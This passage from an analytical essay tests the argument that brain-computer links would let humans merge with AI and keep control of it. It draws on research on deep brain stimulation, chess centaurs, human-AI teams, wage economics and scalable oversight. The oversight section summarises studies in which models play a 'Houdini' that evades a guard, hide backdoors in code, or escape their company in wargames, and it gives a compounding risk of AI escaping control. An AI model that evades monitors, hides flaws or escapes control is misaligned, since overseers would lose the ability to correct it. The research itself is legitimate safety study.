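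More data could even do harm. If brain recordings made Russell's robot Robbie certain of what Harriet wants, it would stop asking her, which would be a problem if it was wrong. And data about what people want doesn't make an AI care about it, just as knowing exactly what his victims want doesn't make a con artist care about them.

Brain links are worth researching as an aid to AI alignment. This use fits Musk's 2024 argument that a friendly AI needs to know people better, but it gives much less support to the 2017 argument that each person has to be linked to their own AI.

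### Who steers whom

Once a device can stimulate the brain as well as read it, an AI can raise Donoso's *B* in two ways. It can give an answer the person values more, or it can stimulate the brain so that the person values the answer it has already given. Training an AI to raise the signal doesn't favor the first way unless its designers make it do so. If the AI can make and test thousands of small adjustments while its owner is still thinking, it will probably steer its owner more than its owner steers it.

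The closest evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send a weak current into part of the brain. Doctors use it for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and are testing it for depression. Some patients have reported alienation, impulsiveness, changes in mood and libido, or "feeling like a robot", according to *Losing Meaning*, a philosophical paper on such treatments. Stimulation may therefore alter what someone feels and chooses even when that isn't its purpose.

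Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Consciousness Disorders; Technical and Ethical Considerations* cites a critical review which found that the ethics literature gives personality changes far more space than their frequency and nature justify. Some changes are welcome. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* describes patients who felt that treatment had restored the person they were before their illness, and others who felt powerless. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* argues that treatment is more likely to increase than reduce severely depressed people's control over their lives, because the illness takes so much of that control away.

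Older devices deliver a set current, which doctors adjust according to what the patient tells them. Newer "closed-loop" devices record brain activity and adjust themselves. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* explains that they aim to respond to a symptom immediately, or even before it appears. That works well for a tremor, but the adjustments no longer depend on the patient's opinion. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* reports that when researchers working on such devices were asked about the ethics, 57 per cent raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One imagined a patient saying, "A tremor doesn't represent me", and contrasted treating a tremor with regulating mood.

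A patient who dislikes the effects of brain stimulation can ask a doctor to change the settings or turn the device off. Someone merged with an AI would need the same option, but would have to decide when to use it with a brain the AI was already influencing.

### Hackers, makers and states

Even with an aligned AI, the link wouldn't be safe if somebody else could take control of it. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* describes how an attacker could change a stimulator's settings to cause problems with impulse control, or use the wrong electrode contacts to bring on unwanted emotions. An attacker would have fewer opportunities with a device in the motor cortex than with one near the circuits for mood, but a link rich enough to make an AI part of the mind would presumably reach those circuits too.

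The device's maker already runs its software, so it wouldn't need to break in. Futurism reported that 27 neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and engineers warned in *Nature* that brain interfaces could give companies, hackers and governments "new ways to exploit and manipulate people". Changing implants is also harder than changing phones, because it requires another brain operation.

Rafferty (2021) argues in the *Journal of Futures Studies* that BCIs could help a totalitarian state last indefinitely. Dictators fear secretly disloyal officials, and a device that read attitudes could expose them. One that also stimulated the brain could punish a disloyal thought, or perhaps produce loyalty. Companies would have commercial reasons to keep brain recordings, and governments could demand them, as they already demand other data from technology firms.

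This would take devices that are cheap, precise and in almost everyone's head, and reading political opinions is probably a long way off. Causing distress needs much less precision, however, so a state could misuse a link long before it was good enough for merging. Safety from AI also conflicts with safety from other people. The more a device reveals about what its owner wants, the better an AI can serve the owner, but a secret police force could use the same information against them.

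People could in principle refuse an implant. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) note that supporters of radical enhancement have always said it should be optional. But Turner and Schneider also describe a future in which schools, employers or governments require implants and use them to track people. If premise 6 is true, such requirements may not be necessary, because people who refuse will lose their livelihoods anyway. Faced with that choice, people will get the implant, and may accept terms they would otherwise reject.

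### Whether the person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that everyone who merged with AI would survive to benefit. According to the Library of Congress (2025), her book *Artificial You* (2019) opens in 2045 at a shop called the Center for Mind Design, which sells upgrades such as "Human Calculator" and "Hive Mind". Turner and Schneider add a package called "Merge", which over five years augments all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud. Schneider asks whether the resulting being would still be the customer, even though it may be brilliant and may remember the customer's childhood.

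Whether a customer would survive Merge depends on what a person is, and philosophers disagree about that. If people are essentially their brains, Merge kills the customer. If they are essentially their memories and character, the customer survives as long as the upgrades don't change those too much. If the self is an illusion, as some Buddhist and Western philosophers have held, the customer never had a self that could survive. Schneider doesn't claim to know which view is right and recommends "metaphysical humility". She and Turner want regulators to make companies tell customers about the dispute, as they would about a medical risk. According to Futurism's *Scientist*, she was blunter in the *Financial Times*, where she wrote that merging could amount to "suicide for the human mind".

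The usual reply is that people already survive gradual replacement. Ray Kurzweil, a well-known advocate of merging, says in a passage quoted in Schneider's Nautilus excerpt that even long-lived neurons change all their molecules within a month. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks. If the pattern is what matters, replacing protein with silicon shouldn't make a difference.

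Schneider answers with a story from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The android wakes up healthy and believes it is Jake, but the original Jake climbs out of the scanner and realises he is still going to die. Both have the same pattern and they can't both be Jake, so having the right pattern isn't enough to make someone Jake.

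That is a strong objection to copying, but a weaker one to gradual replacement, where there is only ever one Jake. The main problem with Kurzweil's reply is that ordinary replacement puts back much the same part, whereas an upgrade is supposed to change the pattern. A defender could answer that people change enormously between the ages of 5 and 50 and remain the same person. A slow enough merge might well preserve the person too, at least if memory and character are what count. Musk's third layer would add to the brain without removing anything, so Schneider's argument applies to it less directly than to Merge.

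Premise 5 could still be false even if the customer remained the same person. People remain themselves through religious conversions and addictions that reverse what they want. Five years of upgrades could likewise leave a customer the same person but with aims that came from the upgrades.

### Notebooks and AI systems

Another defence of merging is that people's minds have never been confined to their skulls. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. *Enacting Media* lists the usual conditions for such an extension: the device must be reliable, trustworthy and accessible. Clark applies the idea to chatbots in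 *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems".

If Clark is right, saying "it's you" about an AI is less strange than it sounds. But Otto's notebook isn't wired to his brain, so an AI on a phone could also count as part of its user's mind, and the argument gives nobody a reason to have surgery. Being part of someone's mind also doesn't guarantee that a tool will serve them well. If someone secretly changed the address in the notebook, it would still be as much a part of Otto's mind, and he would confidently walk to the wrong place.

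An AI can also suggest what to do, which a notebook can't. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" for thinking that falls between what a person intends and what a tool extends. Someone who asks an AI to finish a paragraph may adopt the ending as what they meant all along. The AI has then helped form the intention it was supposed to carry out, which makes it hard to check whether the AI followed that intention.

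Clark has described extended thinking as centred on the organism, with the brain as "the core and currently the most active element", in a passage that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes and disputes. The brain's role could shrink if a person were linked to 10,000 copies of an AI, because the person would then be a small part of whatever did the thinking. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued against merging years ago on the grounds that the biological part of such a hybrid would be insignificant.

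Musk's promise that people will stay relevant can therefore come true for the combined system while the human contributes little, if the AI supplies the ideas, the decisions and eventually the wishes. For the human to stay relevant too, they have to be able to overrule the AI. But niplav points out that once AI is better at most of the work, the human becomes the bottleneck, and AI systems without a human could outcompete the linked pairs. Linked people would then need rules that keep them in charge, and somebody able to enforce those rules, just as people without implants do.

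## What people add when they work with stronger AI

Premise 6 is that linked people keep their place and unaugmented people lose theirs. Hugo de Garis objected, as Sotala and Yampolskiy reported in 2015, that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that a hybrid of the two would hardly differ from a pure machine. His objection implies that the link would make no difference. Even Kurzweil agreed that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace for only a couple of extra decades, according to a passage from the survey quoted in a comment on niplav's post.

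De Garis's objection applies equally to people who don't merge with AI. Someone who works with 10,000 copies of an AI might supply one part in 400,000 of what the group writes, with or without an implant. But a small contribution can still matter a lot. A manager who chooses between two plans supplies a single bit of information, and the whole project may depend on it. The objection is decisive only if the AI is also better at making such choices, which chess players have been testing for more than twenty years.

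### What happened to chess teams

After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which each player consults a program. In online "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, entrants could use any help they liked. A person playing with programs became known as a centaur. Centaurs did better than programs alone, and a pair of American amateurs won the first tournament ahead of grandmasters.

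In *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014), the tournament director Arno Nickel described how the human partners steered games into openings that suited them, ran several programs side by side, told the programs which lines to search more deeply, and chose between moves that the programs rated equally. By then, these teams of humans and programs, known as centaurs, had only a small advantage over programs playing alone. After 18 of the tournament's 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against such programs, lost 13 and drawn 59. If the two sides had been equally strong, centaurs would have won at least 24 of the 37 decisive games about one time in twenty. They also had the advantage of moving first in 54 of the 96 games. A centaur team called Intagrand won the tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

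Even the earlier advantage is less clear than the results suggest. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to check games from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But when he ranked performances by average error size, freestyle players did slightly worse than programs playing alone.

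In 2014 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played Stockfish with help from an older program, and lost. *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* put his program about 200 rating points below Stockfish. A player rated that far below an opponent is expected to score about 24 per cent, so Nakamura would have had to add a great deal to match Stockfish. In 2017 a program won a large freestyle tournament, and the best centaur, a human playing with a program, came third.

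People stayed useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players can take days over a move and consult any program. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to beat opponents by out-researching them. In one game, the programs of the time recommended castling for White, which kept an extra pawn but led to an ending that Black could hold by blockading the dark squares. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning ending too many moves ahead for the programs to find. In 1996, he finished a strong tournament with nine more wins than losses. After programs built on neural networks arrived, he won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Some strong tournaments now end with every game drawn.

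Software also took over the centaurs' other job, deciding which program to trust in a given position. Tyler Cowen pointed this out in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). Researchers had combined up to ten chess systems, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero, so that when one got stuck the program turned to another. The combination beat AlphaZero alone.

A faster link to the computer would hardly have changed this. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits, and a correspondence player has days to send it. Slowness did put the centaurs at a disadvantage in the timed tournaments, because they entered their moves by hand while a program could use every second to calculate. An implant might have kept them ahead a little longer, but they lost their lead mainly because their judgement stopped improving on the programs' choices.

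### When a team beats its better member

Chess suits machines unusually well because its rules never change and every game has a clear result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked at a much wider range of tasks. They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They put the 370 resulting comparisons on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

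Human-AI teams did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team outscored about 74 per cent of people working without AI. But teams did worse than whichever member was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, so an employer who cared only about the measured result would, on average, have done better to use that member alone.

The average combines gains in some tasks with losses in others. Where people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone, with an effect size of 0.54. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. When the same researchers tested bird identification, people were 81 per cent accurate, the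 AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that the better people are at a task, the better they judge when to overrule the AI. That fits both results, though they didn't test it directly.

It also helps to work out how much a person could add at best. Suppose an AI answers a share *a* of questions correctly, a person answers a share *h*, and their mistakes are independent. If the person overruled the AI only when the AI was wrong and they were right, the team would gain

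(1 − *a*) × *h*

Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time and a person is right 70 per cent of the time, including on the questions the AI gets wrong. If the person corrected the AI whenever they knew the right answer and never overruled a correct one, they would add 7 percentage points of accuracy. With an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, they would add 0.7 points. Real people also overrule some correct answers, and with a very good AI they have far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

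People can therefore improve on an AI's results when their mistakes are independent of its mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI. People and AI made different kinds of error, which partly cancelled out. Because their answers were combined, no single doctor had to know when to overrule the AI.

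Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams lost 0.27 when choosing among fixed options and gained 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is probably real.

### Newer studies

Most of the AI in those experiments couldn't hold a conversation. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and her colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. This left some hope that newer systems would make better partners.

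Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. They had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers, with little human involvement. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers. Teams outperformed people working alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 below the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. This shortfall is larger than in 2024, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

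The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody caught. Many of the experiments also used models well behind those of late 2026, because peer review takes time. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because a person with their own part to do doesn't have to keep deciding whether to overrule an AI that is better at the job.

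*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, based on 11,008 answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, and GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 points, enough to beat the model alone. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got only 39 per cent alone, raised people's scores by an estimated 16 points.

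People improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every item the AI got wrong. Being able to ask questions and argue back seems to matter, though the two experiments also used different tasks and a different AI.

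The people who gained most from talking with the AI weren't always those who did best alone. They were better at working out what the AI knew, a skill that didn't help them when they worked without it. An implant wouldn't obviously improve that skill. With GPT-4o, released in 2024, people could help on 29 per cent of the questions. That share would probably be much smaller with a current model.

### Where people still contributed in late 2026

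The most favourable figure for people comes from programming. Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The percentage doesn't measure how much the human did, so it could count both rewriting half the program and typing "use the other database".

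Slow typing probably doesn't explain the 88 per cent. An instruction takes seconds to write, but a programmer spends much longer working out what to ask for and whether the result is right. That work relies partly on judgement and partly on knowledge the AI lacks, such as the fact that an important customer still depends on a feature everyone else has abandoned. Better records could give the AI much of this knowledge without anyone needing a brain implant. Some changes may need a person only because the company requires someone to be accountable for them, a rule it could drop.

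Freelance work shows how quickly the human share can shrink. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete projects that clients had paid people to do at least as well as the professionals did. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent.

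On the other 58.7 per cent, the professional still did better work. Communication speed has almost nothing to do with this, because the agent works alone from the client's brief. People are ahead in skill and judgement on this work, and until the agents improve, they can stay ahead without a brain implant. The index also leaves out freelancers who use an agent for the parts it does well.

Human judgement has long seemed safer from AI in research than elsewhere. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of research, the choice of experiments. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a model. A "researcher", either a person or an AI, described each experiment in words, and a separate AI programmed it, ran it and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

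Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and kept the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same quality with less than half the computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated its advantage at 2.3 times, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37, and its cost at about a thirtieth of the experts'. The advantage of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

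Slow human communication is unlikely to explain this result. People and models both submitted their experiments as written descriptions, and the score counted only the time the chip was busy. Experts could therefore think for an hour between experiments without hurting their score, as long as the whole attempt fitted into 120 hours. They lost on judgement, so this was a capability gap rather than a speed gap.

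This result has two limitations. The experts weren't allowed to use AI to plan or interpret their experiments, so nobody knows whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would have beaten Opus 5.5 alone. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems and made sure that progress on them was quick to measure, so the study didn't test the skill of deciding which problems deserve the effort.

Anthropic's TASTE test, in which a model chooses between two proposals for AI safety research, is closer to that skill. Experienced researchers agree with the answer key an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People seem to be ahead, but the answer key is made up of researchers' preferences, so a model with better taste than the researchers would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

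Of all these contributions, taking responsibility may last the longest. A patient may want a doctor who can lose a licence, and a court can't send a model to prison. The person who signs off on a decision needn't be better than the AI at anything. An implant could even make them less suited to taking responsibility. A signature shows that someone meant to sign, but Erler and Müller ask whether someone would be fully responsible for a harmful command that a device picked up from their brain, since it might have come from an automatic thought they hardly controlled.

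### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Economists' standard reply to the fear that AI will leave people with nothing to do is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo explained in 1817. Even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade by specialising in the work where their relative disadvantage is smallest.

Suppose an AI on a rented computer can write 60 contracts or answer 120 phone calls in an hour, while a person can write one contract or answer six calls. The AI is 60 times as productive at contracts but only 20 times as productive at calls, so the person should answer calls.

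If the person spends an hour taking six calls, the AI saves three minutes, enough to write three more contracts. The person could have written only one contract in that hour. Both sides therefore gain at any price between one and three contracts for the six calls. Both can still gain from such a trade however good the AI gets, as long as its time is limited and its advantage differs between the two tasks.

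The trouble is the size of the gain. If the computer costs $2 an hour, three minutes of it cost 10 cents. Nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents for an hour of calls, because the AI would do them for that. More generally,

highest wage = cost of an AI hour × (person's hourly output ÷ AI's hourly output)

The person's other option, writing one contract, is worth about 3 cents. So the theory guarantees a wage between 3 and 10 cents an hour, but it doesn't guarantee that this wage will buy enough food.

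The cost of computing matters more than the principle. If chips were so scarce that the computer cost $400 an hour, the same person could earn up to $20. People may do reasonably well as long as there are too few computers for all the valuable work AI could do. But cheaper chips and more efficient models both lower the limit on what they can earn.

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. They too had a comparative advantage in some work, but that work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. People, unlike horses, can own shares and vote, so they don't have to live on wages alone.

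The formula also fails where customers want a human. Someone who pays to hear a pianist, or wants a priest at a funeral, may place no value on an AI's output, so the AI's price wouldn't limit the human's wage. It is uncertain how many people could live on such work, since their customers also need a source of income.

### Being useful and having influence

Usefulness and influence don't always go together. Enslaved people did most of the work on Caribbean sugar plantations and had almost no say in running them. A child who inherits a company may have a great deal of influence without being useful. Still, being needed often helps people gain influence. After the Black Death killed a large part of England's population, the surviving labourers could demand better pay, and Parliament couldn't hold wages down for long.

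In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. AI could take over each of these roles through a series of individually sensible decisions. For example, a company might replace its accountants with AI to save money, and a ministry might then do the same because the company did.

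In the account given by Kulveit and his colleagues, institutions face less pressure to look after people as people become less necessary, and the losses reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws then make it easier to replace more people. They think this could leave humanity permanently unable to steer its own future, even if no AI seizes power or disobeys its owner.

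The argument is strongest for the use of force. In August 1991 the attempted coup in Moscow failed partly because members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Armed robots that obeyed their commander would have stormed it when ordered to.

The argument that states serve people because they need them can look weaker for countries whose institutions are already in good order. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969, which gave its government a source of money that didn't depend much on its citizens' work, and it stayed a democracy. So a state can go on serving people after it needs them less. But Norway is only a partial test, because its government still needed Norwegians as teachers, nurses and soldiers, and they still paid high taxes.

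People could use AI to defend their own interests. If everyone had an assistant that read each new law and explained whom it hurt, voters might notice laws gradually turning against them long before the shift was complete. This would work only if the assistants reliably served their users and voters still had the power to act on the warnings. A company could also use far more computing power for lobbying than most citizens could use for their assistants.

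When people act probably matters most. People still steer 88 per cent of the code changes at a leading laboratory, so they can bargain, strike or refuse. Voters can write rules while governments depend on their support. Kulveit and his colleagues give good reasons to expect human influence to fall if nobody acts, but less reason to think that people will fail to act while they still have influence, although each loss may look too small to fight over.

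### If only some people have implants

A faster link wouldn't have helped much in most of these cases. It wouldn't have improved Edwards's judgement of an endgame or the experts' choice of experiments. Under the wage formula, an implant that let someone answer twelve calls an hour instead of six would raise the most they could earn from 10 cents to 20, but only until the AI also became twice as fast. niplav's point that a link improves people's supervision by only a constant factor also applies to their wages.

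A constant factor could matter a lot in competition between people. Suppose a company needs people to review 1,000 decisions a day and each can review ten, so it employs 100. If implants doubled that number, 50 people with implants could do all the work. Reviewers without implants would lose their jobs, as premise 6 predicts, but people as a whole would do no more of the thinking than before. The company might also spend the savings on having more decisions reviewed, and then fewer people would lose their jobs.

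In Riedl and Weidmann's data, AI on a screen helped the weakest performers most and narrowed the gap in skill by roughly 59 per cent. An expensive implant that only some people could get, or would accept, might widen the gap again. But if Zheng and Meister are right about the speed of thought, an implant would add little for people who can already speak and type, and unequal ownership of AI would divide people far more than unequal access to implants.

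Armed forces may be the first to try enhancing people with brain interfaces. Erler and Müller report that the American and Chinese militaries are considering them for silent communication, faster decisions and the control of drone swarms. Erler and Müller expect soldiers to face more pressure than civilians to accept the devices, because soldiers have to follow orders. If a few hundred officers with brain interfaces could direct an army of drones, a government would have less reason to care whether ordinary soldiers, or the families they come from, were willing to fight. Officers using ordinary screens could have the same effect if the drones needed little direction.

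## How well people oversee AI that is more capable than they are

Premise 6 is about control as well as work, because it implies that people with brain links could go on supervising AI and people without them couldn't. An overseer can fail through lack of time, understanding, information or authority. A faster link would save some of the time it takes to read a report or type an order. But by itself it wouldn't improve the overseer's judgement, reveal information that others have withheld, or give the overseer the authority to shut down a company's computers.

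### Judging a debate between AI systems

Nobody can yet study how people supervise a superintelligence, so researchers create smaller gaps in ability or knowledge between the supervisor and the AI. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge who wasn't shown the story followed three rounds of argument and picked an answer. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

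Human judges answering questions about a story they had not read were right 88 per cent of the time after reading a debate between two AIs. They were right 78 per cent of the time when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and 60 per cent with only the question and the two possible answers. The debate, of at most 900 words, gave the judges most of the information they lacked in about four minutes' reading, whereas the story would have taken more than 20. But they could presumably have understood the story if they had read it, so the result is weaker evidence about overseeing an AI that understands more than they do.

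*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a gap in understanding between the judges and the AI. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known science and technology, such as the dangers of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. About half of the judges began with a mistaken view of the topic. The share who chose the true claim rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards. A single adviser made no clear difference.

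Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but it's less clear that it made people good judges. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eleven. The debates were about 600 words long, which takes about two and a half minutes to read. A brain link might have shortened that time, but it wouldn't have helped the 42 per cent of judges who read both sides and still chose the wrong one.

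Using more judges helped. When Carro and colleagues pooled several people's answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting the judges discuss the question afterwards did not improve accuracy further. In the combined data, judges who were at least 85 per cent confident were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges. An organisation could therefore send cases where judges are unsure to more people.

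Other researchers have tried to make the judge's job easier. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that AI-written criticism has helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI critics also report problems that don't exist. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together to narrow a dispute to a simple point the judge can check. If that works, the judge needs less reading time and less expertise.

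### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight deteriorates as the overseen system gets stronger. They had language models play games between a "Guard", which represents the overseer, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

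1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Here *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* is the Houdini's. The Guard wins half its games if the ratings are equal and one in eleven if it is rated 400 points lower.

Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Engels and colleagues calculated how much better a model gets at each game as its general rating rises. In some games the improvement stops. In one, for example, two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who gets to 16 can always win, and once a model has worked out the winning numbers, a cleverer opponent has no advantage over it. If overseeing AI were like this, people could learn to do it well enough for any AI.

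The games that resemble oversight gave worse results:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

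Debate comes out ahead only because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose a Guard beats an equally able Houdini nine times in ten, and each gains one point of skill at the game for every point its general rating rises. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in one step would work about 47 per cent of the time. Two steps of 200 points would each work 74 per cent of the time, and both would succeed 55 per cent of the time. With three steps, the overall success rate falls to 53 per cent because there are more chances to fail.

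No people took part, and the models misbehaved only because they were instructed to, so the figures are poor forecasts of how often people would fail. They are more useful for testing Musk's argument. A Guard reads and writes as fast as any other language model, so it already has the kind of fast connection to machines that Musk wants people to have, but it still usually loses when the gap in ability is wide. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that overseers would have to be smarter, and gives little support to the view that they need more bandwidth.

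Engels and colleagues also show how the risk adds up over successive generations of AI. Suppose each generation has a 10 per cent chance of permanently escaping control. The chance that people are still in control falls to half after about six and a half years if a new generation arrives every year, and after about 20 months if one arrives every three months. The risk over a given period therefore depends heavily on the speed of AI development, which companies and governments could reduce without giving anybody an implant.

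### Approving what they should reject

People often accept a machine's mistakes even when they can see evidence of them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and her colleagues, students watched instruments in a simple flight simulator. Those without a computer aid noticed 97 per cent of important events, while those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59 per cent of the events it missed. Experts do this too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For beginners the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

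*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with a coding agent. Thirty-six people used it to write short programs. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the automatic checks. Participants had been told in the instructions that those checks covered only the basics. They missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

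Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they caught a defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They could move on when they were satisfied, so those who missed a defect mostly stopped too early rather than running out of time. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

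The typing records are the most directly relevant to bandwidth. Participants who caught a defect spent 62 per cent of the task not typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it. During that time they were probably reading and thinking about the code. Faster output would have saved time only on typing, which was the smaller part of the task for those who caught the defect.

An implant might also help by detecting that someone has stopped paying attention. Participants caught half of the hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only one in eleven if a correct program came in between. The numbers are small, but a well-timed warning could be valuable. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements and heart activity, but neither reliably revealed a lapse. Brain signals might do better, though it would be cheaper to plant a known error now and then and see whether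 the reviewer finds it.

Explanations from an AI can make people worse at overseeing it. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw an AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people without help when the AI was wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. A brain link that only delivered the explanation sooner could easily have the same effect.

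### More than anyone can read

Even an attentive reviewer can't read everything AI produces. AI converted Bun's 500,000 lines of code in under two weeks. Software engineers who review code carefully seldom cover more than about 400 lines an hour, so one reviewer would need about 1,250 hours, or 31 working weeks, to check it all.

Code review looks like the task where more bandwidth would help most, though reviewers go slowly mainly because they have to work out what the code does, rather than because of how fast they can read. If a line has about 40 characters, a pace of 400 lines an hour is 53 words a minute, less than a quarter of the usual reading speed for non-fiction.

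The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a similar problem with text. They used to pay people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that fewer than one in twenty of the reports in 2025 were real, and that many of the false ones came from AI. Maintainers can spend hours disproving a convincing report that took seconds to generate. In January 2026 the project stopped paying, which removed the main reason to send worthless reports and gave the maintainers back some of their time.

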